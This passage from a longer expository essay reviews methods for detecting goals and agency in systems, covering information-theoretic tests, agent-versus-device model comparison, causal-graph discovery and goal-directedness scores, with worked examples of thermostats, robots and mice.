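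Levin also describes embryos that start with several extra eyes and later lose some of them. He thinks the neighbouring cells resist the message by evening out a voltage that differs from their own. But many cells have direct electrical connections to their neighbours, and connected cells tend to even out their voltages anyway, as connected water tanks settle at the same level. To show that the tissue is opposing a disturbance, a tester would therefore have to show that it resists more than its connections alone would predict.

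Levin is right that no single reading from any instrument shows a goal. He is also right that a physical description can leave out the useful level, but fixing that takes a better hypothesis, not a tool with more agency. The claim that only a mind can detect a mind is false for goals as defined here. It partly holds for the ability to follow an argument, which is at the far end of his axis of persuadability. To test whether a listener understood a proof, somebody has to think of a question that only a person who understood it could answer, although a clerk with an answer key could then mark the reply.

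### Information that keeps a system going

Measuring information avoids the need to guess a system's goal, but shared information isn't enough to identify agency, because almost everything shares information with its surroundings. Information here means a statistical relation between two things, measured in bits. Two things share one bit if looking at one answers a question about the other that was as open as a fair coin toss. A rock's temperature carries information about the weather, for example, but the rock does nothing with that information.

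Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a test that separates the information about its surroundings that a system needs to stay in existence, which they call "semantic information", from information it merely has. The tester destroys the correlation between the system and its surroundings, leaves everything else unchanged, and measures the effect on the system's *viability*, its degree of continued existence.

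Three thought experiments illustrate the test. If someone swapped rocks between fields, about as many would crumble to dust over the next year as before. If someone moved a hurricane to another place with a warm ocean and cool air, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. But if someone moved a bird that had hidden food for the winter to a random forest, its memory of where the food is would be useless and it would be more likely to die. The bird's information therefore has a high value, while that of the rock and the hurricane has almost none.

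Moving the bird to a strange forest would scramble its information, but would also expose it to unfamiliar predators. It would be fairer to leave the bird where it is, dig up its food and bury the same amount elsewhere in the same forest. If the bird then fared worse than one whose food the experimenter had dug up and put back, the lost information would be the likely reason.

To measure viability, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy, which is a measure of how widely a system's possible states are spread. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as there are arrangements that make a living *E. coli*. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be in one of the living states. They define viability V as the negative of entropy, so that lower entropy means higher viability. The value of the information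 is then

ΔV = V(normal) − V(scrambled)

with both terms measured after some chosen time.

This formula gives the value of all the information together, but most of it may be irrelevant. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only one, the location of food, affects its survival. To find the relevant part, the tester scrambles the information bit by bit and looks for the smallest amount of information that keeps the system fully viable.

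Their computer model shows how this works. Food lies in one of five places in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle with perfect information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. It moves towards the food and can eat it from one place away. If the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which of these places it is in. It only needs to distinguish three cases: far left, near, and far right, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The information in that distinction is

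2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂ (5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent. Scrambling all its information lowers its viability after five steps by about 22.1 bits, because an agent that goes the wrong way may starve and the model's "dead" state has high entropy.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest defining autonomous agency by semantic information, so that a system with a higher score is more of an agent, but they leave open which measure to use. One of their examples is a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The value of its information is negative, because it would do better without any. The *amount* of semantic information cannot be negative, because it counts the bits that affect viability in either direction. By the definition of agency used here, the mutant seems to pursue a goal, although a disastrous one. The amount would therefore be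 the better guide to whether it has a goal, and the value would be the better guide to whether that goal is good for it.

Neither measure works for goals that have nothing to do with survival. If a tester scrambled a thermostat's information about the room, the room might go cold, but the thermostat would last just as long. Both measures would be close to zero, so the tester would not detect the goal. A homing torpedo destroys itself by succeeding, so scrambling its information about the target could make it last longer. Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that staying in existence is almost always necessary for achieving anything else over time. This is a reasonable defence for organisms, but not for many machines.

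Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their test also depends on the scientist's choice of viability measure, system boundary, timescale and starting conditions. They suggest that a computer could find agents automatically by searching for the boundaries and timescales that give the largest scores, but they leave this for future work. Their test is still an advance on counting bits, because it measures what the information does for the system.

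### Flipping one bit at a time

LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure how disturbances travel between a system and its surroundings, and then examine what can be inferred about regulation from the measurements. Most of their experiments use elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all update at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a next value of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

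LuValle and colleagues joined 210 cells into a ring. Ten neighbouring cells, the candidate agent, followed one rule, and the other 200, its environment, followed another. After 64 updates they flipped one cell and compared the next 32 updates with those of an identical ring in which they had flipped nothing. This comparison measures information as well as cause and effect. If a fair coin decides whether to flip the cell, an observer can learn the result of the toss, which is one bit, from any other cell that comes out differently in the two cases, but learns nothing from a cell that comes out the same.

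They calculated three scores, each between 0 and 1. The *outward* score is the share of the environment that changes after a flip inside the agent, counting only the cells that a change has had time to reach. The *inward* score is the share of the agent that changes after a flip in the environment. The *retention* score is the share of the agent that still differs in the last 16 updates after a flip inside it. For this score the program keeps resetting the environment to its undisturbed values, so that a change cannot leave the agent and come back. The three scores combine into a measure of coupling:

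coupling = retention × (outward + inward)

LuValle and colleagues tested 2,000 of the 65,536 possible pairs of rules, each from 16 random starting states. Average coupling was positive for 1,625 pairs and zero for the other 375. Outward influence was stronger in 725 pairs and inward influence in 900. If positive coupling were evidence of a goal, more than four-fifths of these pairs would be candidates, although none had been given a task. A stronger example is a ring that follows rule 90 throughout, under which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. The ring has no task, but its coupling is 0.123, more than five times the average for the 2,000 pairs.

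Retention is an odd sign of agency because a system that holds a variable steady removes the effects of disturbances. A good regulator may therefore have a retention score close to zero, and LuValle and colleagues warn that a system may erase a flipped bit in order to correct it. A vanished effect is a reason to suspect a goal in the test for the controlled variable, but it counts as a lack of coupling in the retention score.

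The scores can also miss influence that shows up only when cells are measured together. Suppose one cell holds a random 0 or 1, and another shows whether that value matches the tester's decision, coded as 1 for flipping and 0 for not flipping. Neither cell alone carries any information about the decision, but together they determine it. A tester who measured them separately would conclude that the flip had no effect.

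A tester also can't judge responsiveness from how complex a pattern looks. In one pair, with rule 30 in the agent and rule 2 in the environment, the agent's activity became far more regular over 512 updates. A standard compression program needed 0.62 bits per cell to store it at the start and 0.14 at the end. But coupling fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

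### Two controllers with the same information

LuValle and colleagues use a task with its own definition of success to connect information with regulation. The task is abstract, but a heating system illustrates it. Every hour, a fair coin toss decides whether a room needs heat. A sensor detects the need, a controller sends a command, and a heater executes it. The system succeeds in a given hour if it heats the room when heat is needed and stays off when it isn't.

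Without information about the need, the system would be right only half the time, however it chose. LuValle and colleagues prove a more exact result. If the system is wrong in a proportion e of cases, and e is less than one half, then each of the three links (need to sensor, sensor to command, command to heater) must carry at least

1 − h(e) bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

For example, a system that is wrong 21.2% of the time needs at least 0.25 bits at every link. The proof works because a chain can carry no more information than its weakest link.

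This kind of regulation therefore requires information only when the need for heat is unpredictable, no single response works every time, and the information has no other route to the heater. If the room always needed heat, a heater stuck on would succeed without any information. Good insulation might keep a room warm without sensing anything. So even if a tester finds no flow of information, something may still be keeping the variable steady.

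LuValle and colleagues then build a second controller that is identical to the first except that it reverses every command. It heats the room when the sensor reports no need and stays off when the sensor reports a need. Reversing a yes-or-no signal loses no information, just as someone who always lies about a coin toss reveals as much as someone who always tells the truth. Both controllers therefore have the same scores for all three links, and any measure calculated from those scores is also the same. Yet if no part makes an error, the first controller succeeds every time and the second never does.

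The result also holds with noise. In the main example, the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the controller 5% and the heater 10%. With either controller, the links carry 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits, which gives a coupling of 0.758. The first controller succeeds 78.8% of the time and the second 21.2%. Simulations of 100,000 trials per controller matched these results. A third controller, which ignores the sensor and acts at random, has a coupling of zero but succeeds half the time, much more often than the second, reversed controller.

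Suppose the unheated room is at 10 degrees when it needs heat and at 20 when it does not, the heater adds 10 degrees, and no part makes errors. The first controller keeps the room at 20 degrees in both kinds of weather. The reversed controller leaves it at 10 degrees in cold weather and heats it to 30 in mild weather, doubling the 10-degree difference that the first controller cancels. This makes it less plausible that the reversed controller is pursuing the opposite goal, though someone could still say that its goal is to keep the room away from 20 degrees. Even then, a tester could not learn from the information scores which of the two opposite goals the system had.

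The scores also cannot show that a system has any goal at all. With the first controller, LuValle and colleagues' equations also describe a telegraph line whose two relay stations pass on each dot or dash with occasional errors. A line with the same error rates as the heating system has exactly the same scores, but it does not restore anything. The heating system is a regulator because its heater affects the room's temperature, which none of the scores includes.

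A tester therefore has to measure an outcome as well as the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test measures viability. If a system's survival depended on the warmth of the room, its information would have a positive value with the first controller and a negative value with the reversed one. LuValle and colleagues propose a similar experiment in which a biologist compares an organism's survival when an information channel is intact and when it is disrupted. The biologist would also have to check that the disruption did not itself injure the organism or cut off its supplies. LuValle and colleagues have not yet tried this on any organism.

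## Comparing a goal-based model with a mechanical one

The two heating controllers had identical information scores, but a forecast that the room would stay near 20 degrees would have been right for the working controller and wrong for the reversed one. In Dennett's account of the *intentional stance*, forecasts like this are the test of whether to treat a system as having goals. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given what it can sense, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. The alternative is the *physical stance*, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Using the intentional stance is justified if it improves the predictions.

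Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, go through three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curve, whereas Newton's laws predict the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, Orseau and colleagues use the neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. To predict a move from that line, an observer has to know what a good move looks like. A beginner would learn from it only that the network will probably win.

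Saying that a goal-based model "improves the predictions" is vague unless someone specifies which other model it must outperform and by how much. Comparing two explicit models lets the tester measure the improvement as a number.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot starts each trial in the middle of a corridor with food at the right end, and has reached the food in all 20 trials so far. The goal-based model is that the robot seeks food, and the mechanical model is that it goes right. Because its wheels can slip, both models assign a probability of 0.9 to reaching the food on each trial, so each assigns a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, to the 20 successes. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results under one model divided by their probability under the other, is therefore 1, and more trials with the same setup would not change it.

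The tester then moves the food to the left end. "Seeks food" still predicts success with a probability of 0.9, but "goes right" now predicts it with a probability of only 0.1. Suppose the robot reaches the food in four of the next five trials. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the failure divides it by 9:

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.1⁴ × 0.9) = 9³ = 729

How much this should convince the tester depends on what they believed before. Suppose they gave "seeks food" a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of 729, so the new odds are 729 to 99, or a probability of about 88%.

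The ratio of 729 depends heavily on the probability of 0.9. If the robot slips so often that the models' probabilities of success are 0.6 and 0.4, the same five trials give a ratio of only 1.5³, or about 3.4, and the initial 1% rises to about 3%. The tester should therefore set these probabilities before moving the food, perhaps by measuring how often the wheels slip.

A bigger problem is that both models may be wrong, and the robot may instead follow the smell of food. This third model also predicts success with a probability of 0.9 wherever the food is, so moving the food cannot distinguish it from "seeks food". Suppose the tester had begun by giving "seeks food" 1%, "follows the smell" 10% and "goes right" 89%. After the same five trials, "seeks food" would have a probability of about 9%, and "follows the smell" about 90%. The earlier figure of 88% was correct only on the assumption that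 one of the first two models was right, because the trials can't count against a model that the tester leaves out of the comparison.

To include the new rival model, the tester could seal the food in an airtight glass box at one end and leave a rag that smells of food at the other. A robot that can see the food and wants it should go to the box. If the robot goes to the rag, the result is less clear, because smell may be its only way of finding food. The tester should then run several more trials. A robot that seeks food and can learn should stop going to a rag that never leads to any, while one that only follows smells should keep going back.

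### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues developed a general method for this kind of comparison, using two whole classes of model, "devices" and "agents". A device model directly specifies what the system does in response to each input. An agent model specifies what the system is trying to achieve and derives its actions from that goal.

The test case for the method is a yellow triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to what is in the square ahead of it and to its own last move. With six things it can face and four possible last moves, there are 24 situations. Each allows four responses, so there are 4²⁴, or nearly 300 trillion, fixed rules. The program predicts each move from the triangle's earlier moves in the same situation, without testing the rules one by one. The first time the triangle is in a given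 situation, the program gives each direction a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, the program raises the probability of left to 2/5 for the next time it is in that situation, and to 1/2 if it goes left again.

An agent has one of four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. The program works out the best moves towards each balloon from every square, and assumes that an agent usually makes one of them but sometimes makes a mistake. It does not need to know how often, because it averages over all possible rates of error. It then averages over the four goals. If A is the resulting probability of the triangle's path under the agent models, and D is its probability under the device models, then

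P(agent) = A / (A + D)

This formula treats agents and devices as equally likely at the start. Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithms of A and D, so a lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference between the two scores multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
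| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight path favours "agent" by odds of more than 900 to 1. The route to the blue balloon contains many mistakes, but it favours "agent" by nearly 100,000 to 1 because it is long and no simple reaction to the square ahead would have brought the triangle through that part of the maze. A tester who expected an agent to play perfectly would have missed this evidence.

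The change of target shows how much the score depends on what the models allow. The score of 30.3 comes from agent models that can occasionally switch goals. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.1, so the same path would have counted as strong evidence for a device.

Orseau and colleagues say that it may be tempting to describe the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but that this description loses its appeal beside the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". They are probably right, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Their program never compared the two descriptions, because avoiding walls was not one of its four goals.

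The random path also shows how leaving out a rival model can mislead. The program gave "device" a probability of 92%, but a model that gave each direction one chance in four at every step would have scored 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either class. Devices did fit the path less badly than agents, but someone who read only the 92% would have thought that the triangle was following a rule.

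Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that could in principle handle any system. Its devices are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Some of these programs contain a goal and a planner that works out how to reach it, so the devices include every agent. The agent model can then outscore the device model only by a limited margin, which depends on how many bits it takes to write a planner. To avoid this, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones. But if planning is penalised in devices and not in agents, everything may start to look like an agent, so they would also double the penalty for the length of an agent's goal. These adjustments are reasonable, but none of them is based on the system's behaviour.

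### Would it act differently?

The method judges a system only by what it actually does. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it could therefore mistake a lucky accident for an agent, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock may not be the best example, since "it stays where it is" is about as simple as a description of a device can be. The objection does apply to the robot in the corridor before the tester moved the food. Kenton and colleagues add that when a system has only two possible actions, the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal cannot shorten it.

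"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the proposal with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. There is cheese in the right square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left one. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

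0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

A mouse that chooses the left square has a 0.3 probability of getting the cheese. The probability is higher on the right, so a mouse that wants cheese should choose right. If the tester changes the setup so that the cheese is more likely to be on the left, the mouse should choose left instead.

The tester can also leave the cheese alone and change the ice, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. It should then choose left to end up on the right. This is a harder test than moving the cheese, because a mouse that always ran towards the smell would pass when the cheese moved but fail when the ice changed. The equivalent in the corridor would be to cross the robot's wires so that the command to go right drives it left. If the robot has a fixed rule of steering towards the stronger smell, it will now drive away from the food every time. If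 it pursues a goal and can learn, it should start to reverse its commands, although the tester still would not know whether the goal was the food or the smell.

The mouse can only adapt to a change it knows about, so a tester who altered the ice for a single trial would learn nothing from the mouse's failure to respond. Kenton and colleagues suggest keeping each change in place over many trials and measuring the mouse's choices once it has stopped learning.

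#### Finding the goal in a causal graph

Kenton and colleagues record the results of such experiments in a *causal graph*. An arrow runs from A to B if changing A, with everything else held fixed, changes B. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese, so the graph begins as

choice → position → cheese

Each of these three variables also has a *mechanism*, which determines how it behaves. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for the cheese is the probability that it is on the right. Changing either of the last two mechanisms changes the mouse's policy, so the graph gains an arrow from each of them to the policy. In a system with no agents, changing one mechanism would not change the others. Kenton and colleagues give the example of air temperature,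 which depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous.

The tester still has to find out whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to be in a certain square. The tester first makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets any. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Next the tester makes the position independent of the mouse's choice, perhaps by carrying the mouse to a random square. If the mouse no longer adapts to where the cheese is, it had been adapting because of what its choice could achieve. The tester then labels the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

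Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right labels, but only under demanding assumptions. Every agent must respond to every change in the best possible way and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Nothing else in the graph may adapt for the sake of later effects. The tester must also be able to change every mechanism at will. When two agents share a goal, the procedure wrongly treats them as one. It can also find only what the tester has included in the graph. If the tester left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as the goal.

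Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler that responds to the same signal, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. For the same reason, they count the training of an AI system by trial and error as an agent, but usually not the finished policy, which no longer changes.

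The thermostat still has a goal by the definition used here. Kenton and colleagues test for a further ability, finding new means when the old ones stop working. A tester should report both whether a system has a goal and whether it has this ability, because the second result reflects an important difference between a thermostat and a mouse that can relearn its steering.

The graph can also reveal influence that a simpler analysis would miss. A system that recommends articles might push its readers towards extreme opinions, because extreme readers are easier to predict. An earlier proposal would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader's original opinions, so that it would have no reason to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build such a model from records of past readers' behaviour. If articles changed people's minds in a different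 way, those records would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the system's recommendations. This is the kind of dependence that the test is designed to detect.

### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a model based on a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does. For each level of success at a proposed goal, they model behaviour that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. They then choose the level whose model best fits the system's behaviour. The score is the average log probability that this model gives to the system's actions, minus the same average for a model that chooses actions at random.

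Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best goal-based model also gives this a probability of 0.8, so the score is

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. The robot in the corridor, which succeeds 90% of the time, would score 0.37. If the food is always on the right, a robot that just goes right gets the same score. If the food is equally often at either end, a robot that seeks it still scores 0.37, but one that goes right scores zero. The measure therefore requires the food's position to vary, just as the simple comparison did.

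In a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score also falls as the goal becomes easier to reach, even if the system still acts perfectly. When many ways of acting would succeed, success is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach the goal.

Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 on this measure. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that neither mouse's record is likely to be an accident, and note that a minus sign could mark the mouse that runs away. They also warn that the score depends on which variables the tester chooses. Any system without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly the actions it performs. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.

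### Several readings of one system

A system's behaviour depends on both its beliefs and its goals, so an observer may be able to explain the same behaviour with different combinations of the two. Suppose a robot goes right on every trial, wherever the tester puts the food. It may want to be at the right end, or it may want food and believe, whatever its sensors detect, that the food is on the right.

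*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) presents a mathematical framework for such readings. It assumes that the observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. A reading consists of an imaginary world, which represents what the system believes, and a signal of success in that world, which represents what it wants. The reading is consistent if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imaginary world, regardless of what the real world is like.

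By this standard every system has at least one consistent reading. For example, we can read a stone as believing that nothing it does affects its success, in which case doing nothing is as good as anything else. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter requirement, that the system's behaviour must be the *only* best one in the imaginary world. They prove that the systems with such a reading are exactly those that behave without randomness. If choosing at random between two actions were the best a system could do, always choosing one of them would be just as good, so the random behaviour would not be the only best one. And for any system without randomness, there is an imaginary world in which a single departure from its actual behaviour would make success impossible.

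A system usually has many consistent interpretations, some quite different. Suppose a system wants to succeed once and cannot tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that its last action succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, only action B will bring success. The best choice is B, because A works only if the system has already succeeded. An observer who sees it choose B can consistently interpret it as sure that it has failed so far, or as 90% sure that it has succeeded and uninterested in succeeding again.

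McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" and a challenge to Orseau and colleagues' method. If every system without randomness is the perfect agent for some combination of beliefs and goals, then no pattern of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by allowing only four goals and assuming that the triangle knows the maze. Their experiments can therefore provide evidence about whether the triangle pursues one of those goals in that maze, which is a narrower question than whether it is an agent.

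In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) also ask whether a system's workings are consistent with a reading as a rational agent, instead of comparing how well different stances predict its behaviour. Consistency alone seems too weak to detect agency, since the stone's workings are also consistent with such a reading. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework does not yet include Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that this difference is related to limits on a system's memory and reasoning. Whether a system with many readings really has goals is a separate question from whether one of those readings predicts its behaviour well.

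### Why simplicity does not settle the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot choose among the readings by taking the simplest if the system may be irrational. They split behaviour into a *reward function*, which is how much the system values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the system's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both parts at once, which is like finding two numbers from their product alone.

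Suppose a robot always goes to the food. The sensible account is that it values food and plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument provides four others that fit its behaviour equally well:

- The robot values nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- It values making exactly the moves that it makes, and always does what it values most at that moment.
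- It dislikes making exactly those moves, and always does what it values least.
- It hates food and plans as badly as possible, so it always ends up with what it hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows everything the system would do, so more observation can't help. They contrast this with two more familiar problems. The first is that doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. The second is that several goals can lead to the same behaviour in one environment. Watching a perfectly rational system in other environments can separate these goals, as moving the food did, but this may not work for an irrational system, because its mistakes could account for anything it does.

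Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account that fits must reproduce the system's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The first three accounts in the list add only a few lines to that program, so they are among the simplest possible. The account of the food-hating robot is the sensible account with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as long.

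A sensible account of a human being is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible account has to specify how much of each offer came from what the buyer wanted and how much from the irrelevant number. The behaviour alone does not provide this information, and people disagree about it, both between and within cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of their argument is not a proof. Their results also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was a single symbol.

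The argument still leaves room for detecting goals. The account "It values making exactly the moves that it makes" predicts nothing about the next trial without a separate model of which moves the robot will make. If that model predicts that the robot will go wherever the food is, the prediction comes from the idea that the robot seeks food. A tester who must write down predictions before moving the food can therefore ignore the first three accounts.

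The claim that the robot hates food is harder to dismiss, because it makes exactly the same predictions as the sensible account, including what happens when the food is moved or the wires are crossed. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same difficulty in practice, since it gives a mouse that runs from cheese as high a score as one that runs to it. The definition of a goal used here helps, because it depends on what a system brings about and not on what it likes. The robot's goal is therefore to reach the food, even if we suppose that it hates food.

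### Assumptions that help

That definition works well for systems that mostly succeed, but it can go wrong when a system fails in a regular way. A man who runs for the same train every morning and always misses it does not have the goal of missing it. His record of arrivals alone does not show this, so we have to make further assumptions about him. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People evidently share many of them, because they often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational.

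The most common assumption is that a system usually does what is best for its goal and makes mistakes at random. Orseau and colleagues assume this of their agents. It rules out the food-hating robot and is often close enough to the truth, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. Under this assumption, a smoker who tries to quit but lights a cigarette every evening would seem to have no wish to stop.

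A tester who assumes that a system is competent is on safer ground if the assumption is limited to easy tasks. The tester gives the system a simple choice with all the relevant information, takes its behaviour as a guide to its goal, and uses that goal to identify its mistakes in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand against Bob. Only one hand he could hold would beat hers, but he has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Her choice would be much more informative if she could see Bob's cards. Calling only with the better hand would suggest that she wants the money, and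 calling only with the worse one would suggest that she wants to lose.

A tester might also be able to look inside the system. If Alice were a program, her code might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when the chance was above one half. A different program might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was below one half. Reading the code would then reveal the goal after a single hand. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a variable named "chance of winning" need not represent that chance. The tester would have to change Bob's cards or his behaviour and check that the variable changes as it should.

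Making the task easier also helps identify the goals of very simple systems. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's light-seeking machine overshoots, so a tester who looked only at where it ended up might conclude that it avoids light. If the tester slows its steering enough to stop the overshooting, a machine that seeks light should settle on the lamp, while one that avoids light should still turn away.

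## How the verdict depends on the observer

Before slowing down the light-seeking machine, the tester has already decided that the machine ends at its casing, that its distance from the lamp is worth recording, that a minute is long enough to watch, and that its possible goals are to seek light or to avoid it. These decisions about boundary, variables, timescale and candidate goals make up the tester's *frame*, and a different frame might lead to a different verdict.

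Observers who share a frame can still disagree because they have different purposes or can put in different amounts of effort. Someone who only wants a warm room can think of a thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees, while an engineer who has to repair the thermostat needs to know how it is wired. Observers also differ in ability, so a grandmaster may see a plan in a chess game where a beginner sees only moving pieces. The frame affects which question the observer asks, purpose and available effort affect how good an answer has to be, and ability affects whether the observer can find one.

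### Where the thermostat ends

The heated room of the earlier example stays close to 20 degrees in cold weather. What has the goal of keeping it warm?

Suppose the tester draws the boundary around the sensor alone. The sensor has no goal. If someone warms it in their hand, its reading rises and it does nothing to cool itself. When it is on the wall of the room, its temperature returns to about 20 degrees after a cold draught, but only because the heater warms it, much as the car pulled the trailer back into line.

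If the boundary includes the sensor, the heater and the dial that connects them, the system has a goal. It warms the surrounding air whenever the air is too cold, and it would do the same in another room of similar size.

A boundary around the whole house makes the indoor air part of the system, so the house acts on itself and not on its surroundings. It still has a goal, because the definition of agency used here covers both kinds of action. But the walls are now part of the system too, and thick walls slow the loss of heat without sensing anything. A stone house might cool by only a degree or two on a winter night with the heating off. A tester who watched for a single night could mistake this for control, but after a few weeks the house would be about as cold as the street.

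If the boundary also includes the residents, 20 degrees may no longer be the goal. Residents turn the dial down at bedtime or after an expensive bill, so the setting is a means to affordable comfort. If the boundary included everything, even the weather, nothing outside could disturb the system, and the tester could not run the test.

These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they apply to different systems. The sensor and its heater together have a goal that the sensor alone lacks.

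### Four properties that need a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like these affect every part of a verdict about agency. They work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn to achieve a goal by trial and error. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition, on which an agent has a boundary between it and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal.

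The boundary between an agent and its surroundings can depend on the observer. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, we may count a stick as part of the person using it or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, an observer could count a program's whole neural network and its random number generator as the agent, or only the last few layers of the network. The choice of boundary can even change which policy is best.

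Abel and colleagues illustrate the source of action by comparing a bird flapping its wings with a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. The wall moves, but the energy comes from the ball and its operator. To make this distinction in general, they use Kenton and colleagues' causal graphs, with which a tester can identify an agent only relative to the variables the tester has included.

An observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. The observer could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everybody that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, such as Dennett's rule that the description should be useful.

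Whether a system adapts may also depend on the observer. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, so its output adapts to the temperature. But it follows the same rule every day, so we could also say that it never adapts. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

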